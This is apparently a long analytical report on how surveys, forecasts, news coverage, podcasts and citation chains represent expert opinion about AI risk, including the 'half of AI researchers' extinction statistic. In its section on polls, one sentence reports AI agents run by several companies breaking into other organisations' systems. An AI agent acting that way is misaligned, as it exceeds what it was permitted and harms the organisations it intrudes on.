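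Twenty of the 25 participants (80 percent) named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share cannot be generalised to all AI researchers because of how the participants were recruited. The team invited 182 people, finding some through papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus.

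Citing only the 20 people who called the risk severe overstates the group's alarm. Sixteen transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power or data, so at least 11 people both called the risk severe and gave a reason why explosive growth might not happen. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for another result. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research models increasingly to themselves. The results section counts only the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half of whom expected this. The figures may differ because one author sorted the interviews into themes by hand, while an AI system sorted the answers for the charts. A writer could cite either 68 percent from the abstract or 50 percent from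 the results.

Field and colleagues also found that people at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered Barfield a simpler explanation for the difference: people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them.

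LEAP found no such divide. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time on each question. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so averaging could easily have hidden a difference between those companies and everyone else. The interviews were much better than LEAP at finding such a difference, though much worse at showing its size.

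The interviewers asked people what would change their minds, and 22 of the transcripts contain an answer. Quotable opinions usually don't include one. One professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Others mentioned successes in mathematics competitions, or the length of the tasks AI can finish alone. A reader who knows what an expert's doubt depends on can check later whether the expert still has a reason for it.

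### Forecasts and results

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how much AI would advance by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
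| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

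These forecasters came mostly through a newsletter and social media, and most were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would turn out extremely badly. They were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks and too cautious about two more, even though a reader might have dismissed them as enthusiasts. They also underestimated revenue by nearly half, but clearly overestimated how worried the public would be.

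The starting levels for FrontierMath and SWE-bench make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score from 55 to about 72 percent, so people who answered late had less far to extrapolate. The revenue figure was also out of date, but this explains only part of the miss. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and even tripling that, as the bolder forecasters did, gives only $19.2 billion.

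People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well in a year of forecasting, so forecasting well for a year doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI suggests this may be because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and also think the scores are weak evidence of how close such machines are. Unlike most jobs, benchmark tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and clear answers.

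The FrontierMath figures in the table don't cover Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. If that rise of more than 92 points in 14 months had been steady, a six-month-old score would have been about 40 points too low.

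Most of the LEAP experts had not expected this. In 2025, only 23 percent of them predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. They also estimated the chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81 percent, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30 percent or less. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This result favours the optimists over the pessimists by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7 to 1. That is modest evidence about whose judgment to trust on the next question, although the proof came 14 years before the deadline, which suggests that even many of the optimists expected slower progress.

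### Doubts and boasts that went out of date

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested *reasoning models*, language models that write out long chains of thought before answering. They used puzzles that they could make gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain level of difficulty, beyond which the paper reports a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that level they also began to write less reasoning, though they hadn't reached their length limit. Sceptics welcomed the paper as proof that the models don't really reason.

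Part of the collapse may occur because longer solutions leave more chances for error. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, regardless of the number of discs, and never corrects its mistakes would finish seven discs without an error 88 percent of the time, ten discs 36 percent of the time and twelve discs less than 2 percent of the time.

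The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with the chatbot Claude. It argued that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and that models could write a short program to solve a tower of 15 discs. It also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles that the models failed have no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but people still cited it as a refutation.

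The reply doesn't refute everything in Apple's paper, which did find a real weakness in one model. The model could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Many people concluded from the paper that reasoning models were close to their limits, and that conclusion hasn't lasted. Later that summer an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Field and colleagues mention, and the Tier 4 results followed a year later. It is still accurate to write that certain models failed certain puzzles in June 2025. But writing in December 2026 that "Apple researchers found that AI can't reason" is selective citation, even though nobody has retracted the paper.

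Enthusiasts were also embarrassed that October. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website listing which are still open. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post.

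Finding those papers was useful, since a specialist had missed them. But "found" can mean either discovered or looked up, and most people who read that an AI has found the solution to an open problem will assume the AI solved it. If Weil had written that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open, the statement would have been true but would still have misled readers.

In October 2025, a writer could fairly cite the boast and its correction as a warning about announcements from AI companies, and that is still true. But by the time of the Riemann proof at the latest, the episode was no longer useful evidence that AI can't solve open problems.

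A quoted opinion about AI's abilities therefore needs the date it was given, which may be much earlier than the publication date. O'Donovan and colleagues' paper is dated March 2026, but its survey answers are from the summer of 2024, so a reporter who calls it "a 2026 survey" makes them look almost two years more recent than they are. The surveyed researchers answered a year before Tier 4 of FrontierMath was published.

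## Studies of who is quoted about AI

Most people never read surveys of AI researchers, so they learn about expert opinion mostly from the people reporters quote. Several teams have counted those people, usually by employer, because it is much easier to find out where someone works than what they think.

### Executives and professors

The most detailed count covers ten German newspapers. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, used software to extract every personal name from 851 articles about ChatGPT and similar tools that the newspapers published between November 2022 and April 2024. They dropped anyone the articles didn't quote and coded the rest by hand. People talking about language models appeared 1,247 times. Company representatives and scientists each made 30 percent of these appearances, and politicians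 made 12 percent.

The tie between companies and science depends on how one classifies scientists who work in company laboratories, such as Google DeepMind's. If they are counted with companies, the split becomes roughly 34 percent for companies and 26 percent for science.

Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, 32 times. Together they made only about 5 percent of the appearances. Lüders and colleagues stress that 715 of the people they counted, or 83 percent, appeared just once, but that figure makes the coverage sound more varied than it was. The other 145 people each appeared more than once and made 532 appearances, or 43 percent of the total.

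Companies have a larger lead in counts from other countries. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen) examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018, and *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined three months of the *New York Times*. Lüders and colleagues also cite an American newspaper analysis by Chuan and others.

| Coverage | What the researchers counted | Companies | Academics or scientists |
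|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 | Different sources | 33 percent | Roughly 17 percent |
| American newspapers, study from 2019 | Articles with at least one such source | 65 percent | 29 percent |
| Ten German newspapers, 2022 to 2024 | Appearances by people quoted | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| *New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67 percent | At most 33 percent |

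These rows can't be ranked. An article that quotes one executive and three professors would count once for each side in the second row, but as three professors to one executive in the third. The *New York Times* sample also included stories that would be expected to quote companies, such as one about the dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X.

Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert". It tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, so a reader could easily conclude from the labels that the sceptics knew less.

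However, an expert's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, is worried about extinction and LeCun, who spent years at Meta, is not, but a count by type of employer would put both in the same category.

### For AI or against it

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) came closest to counting opinions. Coders read articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States and found 1,588 that offered an interpretation of AI, for example as progress or as a threat. They recorded who offered each interpretation and, where it was clear, whether that person was for or against AI.

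Journalists themselves offered 63 percent of the interpretations, business people 13 percent and scientists just under 12 percent. Most kinds of speaker were favourable more often than not. Politicians and business people were the most enthusiastic, while campaigners, ordinary citizens and non-scientific experts were the most critical.

This finding doesn't show what the scientists thought about existential risk. A biologist who praises AI for working out the shapes of proteins would count as favourable even if they also saw a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. The sample is also old, ending on 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

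Zai and colleagues also analysed the articles with software, and the results were very different from those of the human coders. Politicians became the most frequent voices, with 33 percent, and the journalists' share fell to 15 percent. One reason is that the software counted people whenever they were the subject of a sentence, even if they weren't speaking. Human coders found mostly favourable views of AI as progress, but the software found mostly unfavourable ones. These differences are a reason to check, before quoting an automated study of AI coverage, whether people also read a sample of the articles.

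Researchers disagree about whether the press oversells AI. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. In another review, Sanguinetti also found mostly positive coverage, with critical views becoming more prominent. But *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022, describes their tone as cautious. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

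The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* also disputes the claim of hype. It examines AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and all compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. João Magalhães, one of the study's two authors, still thinks the newspapers served the interests of big technology companies, because people are less likely to resist something they believe is inevitable.

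Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whom Nielsen cites, makes the opposite complaint, that journalists play up the possibility of extinction. Both complaints could be right, because most articles about AI concern products, companies and jobs. Coverage could be cheerful on average even if every article about extinction were terrifying, so the averages in these studies can't show whether articles about extinction are balanced.

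### Different risks for different readers

The AI dangers people read about depend partly on the news outlet's politics. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 12,385 online articles describing harm from AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 105 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the harms into seven categories, after checking that it agreed well with human coders on 300 examples.

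Coverage differed moderately between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. In the United States, 43 percent of articles on right-wing sites covered malicious use, compared with 36 percent on left-wing sites. Right-wing sites also covered discrimination more. Many of their examples were about chatbots treating conservatives unfairly, whereas left-wing sites wrote about a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of colour.

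In coverage of AI safety, left-wing sites tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-wing sites tended to write about extinction or loss of control. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but don't count them, so its size is unknown. Their software also downloaded only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. In the extended version of *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Forbes supplied 836 of the American articles and the *New York Times* 366.

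In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 articles by who wrote them. Academics wrote 31. Their most common discipline was computer science, but no computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The study suggests that Swedish computer scientists don't want to focus on the subject.

That may be true, but it doesn't mean they think the risk is small. In the London survey, only 3.4 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. If academics write articles about whatever worries them most, and if all 31 had been computer scientists with the same worries as the London respondents, the chance that none would choose existential risk is

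0.966³¹ = 0.34,

or about one in three. With fewer computer scientists, the chance is higher still.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared the experts quoted in the news with a survey of the field, and nobody else appears to have done so. Researchers studying climate coverage could at least compare articles with the IPCC's findings, or compare how often contrarians and highly cited scientists appeared. A study of AI coverage would have to record each quoted expert's answer to a specific question, such as how likely extinction is, and compare the answers with a survey that asked the same question at about the same time. That would be slow because most people quoted about AI never give a number.

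*AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), a working paper, examines who the AI experts quoted in five newspapers were and what they claimed. Its early results show a change in the kinds of experts quoted, but its abstract gives no figures.

Chatbots may repeat newspapers' choices about which experts to quote. Muck Rack, a company that sells a database of journalists, sent millions of queries to four AI services and found that one in four quotes in the responses came from journalism (The Decoder, *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism*). The count doesn't show whether the chatbots told users how many experts held each view.

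### How an expert gets into the story

Lüders and colleagues describe research by the communication scholar Daniel Nölleke, who found that journalists value experts partly for their prominence, reliability and ability to speak concisely. These qualities have little to do with how typical an expert's opinions are. Another scholar, Lutz Hagen, uses the term "opportune witnesses" for experts whom journalists choose because they support the journalist's own argument, which is a clear case of selective citation.

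Companies have an advantage because they make the products that reporters write about. In the British study, nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. An announcement gives reporters a date and somebody to quote, and the result by Vicsek and colleagues suggests that articles become more optimistic when reporters ask nobody else. But companies may be quoted partly for their expertise, since people who build a system often know the most about it. About 41 percent of the experts in the German newspapers had practical experience of developing AI, compared with 20 percent who had scientific knowledge of how it works.

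Conflict helps experts on both sides get quoted. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023, CJR's *Q&A* (2023) contrasted the signatories with "many experts" who thought such warnings misplaced or premature. It quoted a tweet by the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the warnings to a fake monster in *Scooby-Doo*. The phrase "many experts" would have fairly described either side. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which gives a rough count, 48 percent of respondents had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

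*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media sometimes cover criticism of existential-risk concerns extensively, while academics have paid it much less attention. Its example is Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic who questioned these concerns at a conference a month after Hinton announced that he was leaving Google.

### Guests on one podcast

A podcast host can interview one guest for several hours, so the host needs guests whom people want to hear for that long. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions and the reasons for them, including unstated ones. Two people checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196.

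| Topic | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 |

Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk were both well represented on the podcast, and the figures for jobs show that it was not pessimistic about every topic. But the 106 pessimistic conclusions are not a count of pessimistic guests, because one guest could supply several. Only 8 percent of the conclusions on existential risk were neutral. It is unclear how someone who put the risk at 5 percent, the usual median among published AI researchers, would be classified, since that person might consider 5 percent reassuringly low or alarmingly high.

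Koçak and colleagues illustrate the debate with Fridman's podcast interviews of LeCun, who said that the dangers are manageable, and Yampolskiy, who said that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. A listener who heard only those two episodes would have heard only the extremes of expert opinion.

The podcast is much better at showing why people disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where they conflicted. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the underlying conflicts concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent present facts, and 11 percent values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

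A short news quotation usually keeps the expert's conclusion and drops the reasons for it. The median argument in the podcast had five premises, too many for most articles, but one would often be enough to tell readers what the dispute is about. For example, "LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough to fix" is more useful than "LeCun dismisses the risk" and only a few words longer.

### After Jacob Coxon resigned

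On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He was on CNN by the next night. A week after the resignation, TIME published Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, with a summary line about "the industry's growing alarm".

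Coxon made a claim about what a whole group believes, and outlets tried to support it by finding more members of that group. Zeteo collected its nine experts, including Coxon, from about 72 hours of posts. Several still worked at the companies they were worried about. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

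The list is good evidence that Coxon was not alone. It also makes the fear harder to dismiss as one that only outsiders feel, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic explicitly denied that the fear was marketing. But the list is very weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. If the leading companies employed 5,000 researchers (an invented number) and 2 percent of them were this worried, there would be 100 people to choose from, enough for eleven such lists. Wang tried to describe the wider group, but people's peers tend to think as they do. Showing that alarm is "growing" would require at least two measurements of the same population.

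The nine also didn't all say the same thing. Hubinger gave a figure for the risk of extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", though he found the pace of development terrifying. Both appeared under a headline about AI killing everyone "very soon". When Zeteo published the list, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views, about 80 times as many as Wolfe's 506,000. Hubinger holds a more senior job and posted earlier, which must explain some of the gap. Still, people following the story on social media were far more likely to see Hubinger's estimate than Wolfe's statement that he didn't have one.

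Zeteo's format did not allow for a researcher who disagreed with Coxon, and the Axios article comparing individual estimates of the risk included no low ones. The opposition that Hendrix (2026) describes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* came from President Trump, who blamed "negative forces" for raising the issue and wanted to stay ahead of China. He was objecting to slowing down, which does not show whether researchers shared Coxon's fear.

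An employee who resigns over concerns about AI is more newsworthy than one who stays and isn't worried. But other employees' silence doesn't show that they are calm, because they may be afraid to criticise their employer. Coxon claimed that senior researchers soften their language in public. An anonymous survey of the companies' technical staff would be the obvious way to find out how worried they are.

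### The dispute over "The AI Doc"

In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in cinemas on 27 March 2026, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks many people whether AI will ruin his child's future. Weiss-Blatt attacked the film in a Techdirt review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. The review's main example of false balance is that the film puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

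A charge of false balance is valid only if the evidence overwhelmingly shows that extinction fears are baseless. Weiss-Blatt assumes this but doesn't establish it. The AI Impacts surveys can't prove that the fear is justified, but they show that it isn't confined to a fringe. The description of Yudkowsky is accurate but omits that he co-founded a research institute that works on AI risk.

Weiss-Blatt's criticism is stronger when it concerns particular guests. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster is far from the median view, and viewers can't learn that by seeing him next to Li. Weiss-Blatt also complains that the film gives worried guests "disproportionate authority", which is different from complaining that it treats both sides as equal. Other reviewers noticed that the most frightening predictions come first and that Roher rarely challenges anyone.

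The film's best defence is the range of people Roher interviewed. According to the review itself, he also spoke to Bender, Gebru and other critics who care more about present harms, two enthusiasts for rapid progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Musk agreed but never turned up, so the directors didn't fully control who appeared. A film about one frightened father's search can also reasonably spend time on what frightens him. One reviewer even thought the first half played like an overlong advertisement for AI, because the enthusiasts also got so little pushback.

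Those points answer the charge that the film hid other views, but the audience still can't learn from them how common each view is. A caption with the survey medians would have helped more than another interview.

Some of the review's complaints are factual and don't depend on balance. One guest, Connor Leahy, says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that privacy, consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws already cover AI. Her reply is useful to viewers who thought no laws applied to AI, but those laws mostly govern how companies use AI, and Leahy was talking about developing it.

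### What the polls can't show

By autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Hendrix compares five national polls.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 percent |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55 percent |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77 percent |
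| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64 percent |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 percent |

The polls' questions differ too much to show whether coverage of Coxon changed public opinion. Comparing January's 59 percent with October's 71 would suggest a 12-point jump, while comparing it with the 55 percent from the week after Coxon's appearance on CNN would suggest that the public was unmoved. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polled in the same week and got results 13 points apart, probably because Quinnipiac's wording made slowing down sound like a simple safety check.

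In the January poll, a majority was already uneasy more than seven months before Coxon resigned, so the coverage can't have created that majority. It could have added to it, but so could several events in between. Hendrix mentions AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had broken into other organisations' systems, and Amodei's public call to slow down. Democrats were also using the issue in the midterm campaign. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. That gap might come from different news sources, loyalty to party leaders or older differences in attitudes to regulation.

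Readers' worries could also affect coverage, since editors have good reason to print more about a subject that already concerns their audience. To separate these explanations, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question before and after a story, and find out which of them had seen it. The pollster would also need to ask what they think experts believe. None of the five questions covered this, so the polls can't show whether the stories led anyone to think that most AI researchers agree with Coxon.

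## Claims and open letters traced to their sources

According to a widely known statistic, half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The figure comes from a 2022 survey, but it changed slightly each time it was repeated in an op-ed, a talk and a magazine essay. To find where a claim changed, someone has to trace it back and compare each version with its cited source. Medical researchers have traced claims this way systematically.

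### A belief about muscle

Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated, as likely or as fact, that it also damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-weakening disease. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the 675 citations among the 242 papers that discussed the claim.

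Greenberg compared ten papers that reported experiments. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Three of those six examined 35 patients in total. In 28 patients they found no affected muscle fibres, and in the other seven they found five or fewer, though a typical sample contains thousands.

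Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so the neglect wasn't a grudge against particular scientists.

*Amplification* means making a claim look better supported by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another. If a paper cites two reviews and both cite the same experiment, there are four citations but six paths, because each citation is a path and two more run from the paper through the reviews to the experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all paths. Someone who followed the references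 would have found agreement almost everywhere, but very few experiments.

*Invention* includes turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given for claims about this timing, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

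Authors can also cite a paper but change its meaning, which Greenberg calls *citation diversion*. One experiment found none of the protein's precursor in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited the experiment as confirmation. Greenberg allows that this reading is arguable, but it is a generous one.

Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, by a measure similar to the ones search engines use to rank web pages. This suggests that citation habits gave the claim much of its authority, but doesn't show that the claim is false, because Greenberg analyzed papers and did not examine muscles. Authors might have ignored the six papers because they thought the experiments were poor, but none published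 that criticism, and Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four popular papers.

The problem extends beyond one disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of 72 papers about removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

### Five sentences about hospital patients

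In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction to narcotic painkillers. They found four well-documented cases of addiction in the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, a rate of about one in 3,000. The letter does not cover people who take such drugs at home for months.

By 2017, other authors had cited the letter 608 times. A team that included David Juurlink checked how they had used it, as The Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis* reports. In 439 articles, or 72 percent, the authors cited it as evidence that addiction was rare. In 491, or 81 percent, they didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. These groups overlap, and at least 322 articles must have done both:

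439 + 491 − 608 = 322.

The letter's numbers may well have been correct, but people treated its finding about hospital patients as a finding about everyone. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker calls the letter flawed and says that human susceptibility to faulty reasoning undoubtedly contributed to the American opioid crisis. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin entered the market. This timing can't show how much the letter influenced doctors, because a new painkiller also gives researchers a reason to write about painkillers and cite earlier work.

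Even people who write about the opioid crisis can misreport Porter and Jick's letter. *The opioid epidemic*, a scientific review, describes the four patients as having a well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but Porter and Jick didn't report following any patients after discharge.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The AI slogan started with AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), an earlier round of the survey that later drew 2,778 researchers. The team contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 replies, some of them partial. Three questions concerned extinction or a similar outcome.

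| What people estimated | People who answered | Median | Share who said at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5 percent | 48 percent |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5 percent | Under half |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 162 | 10 percent | Half |

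A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an op-ed in the *New York Times* with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. An excerpt, posted as *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), asks readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it have said there is a 10 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone. It then says that a survey asked "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about the risk, and that half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

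The number 700 covers the whole survey, but only 311 people answered either of the questions that mentioned disempowerment. The op-ed also described respondents as top academics and employees of leading companies, which nobody had checked. They had qualified by publishing a paper at a conference, which many students do. The op-ed did keep the words about disempowerment, in brackets.

Harris and Raskin also used the survey in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying that half of AI researchers put the chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI" at 10 percent or more. This matches the question about control, on which 81 of 162 people gave such an answer, except that the quote omits disempowerment. BroBible's headline also omits the 10 percent, leaving only the claim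 that half of researchers believe AI could cause extinction. If "could" means any chance above zero, this may be an understatement, since three quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote in the TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that "half of AI researchers" put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 percent or more. He linked to the survey, so readers could check the figure, but he didn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, and he didn't mention disempowerment. Later in the essay, he repeated the figure as "half of all AI researchers". Futurism reprinted the first version in a news story.

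The word "half" was quite accurate, since the real figures were 48 and 50 percent of respondents, but "extinction" was less so. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction made up only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Someone who answered 10 percent might have meant a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 9 percent chance that people live on without power over their future. Under the slogan, this person would count as seeing a 10 percent chance of extinction.

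Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls the slogan "a FALSE claim". That is fair if it refers to the slogan's literal wording, which is about extinction and all AI researchers, but not if it refers to the survey's main result that about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of something terrible.

The survey also reached readers by many routes. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of it, five of them in the *New York Times*. A subscriber who read all five could easily have felt that evidence was piling up, but it was the same 738 people each time. (Later rounds of the survey did produce new evidence, with broadly similar results.)

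### The aeroplane and the asteroid

The aeroplane comparison makes a 10 percent risk easy to understand. It doesn't exaggerate the average answer in the 2022 survey, where the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14 percent.

The plane comparison changes what the survey answers were about. Respondents were guessing about future machines, with no deadline, while a passenger boards one finished plane for one flight. Aircraft engineers can also test the parts and count past crashes. The comparison leaves out the quarter of respondents who put the risk at zero. It also leaves out the 24 percent chance that respondents gave, on average, to an extremely good outcome, which might matter to a passenger deciding whether to fly.

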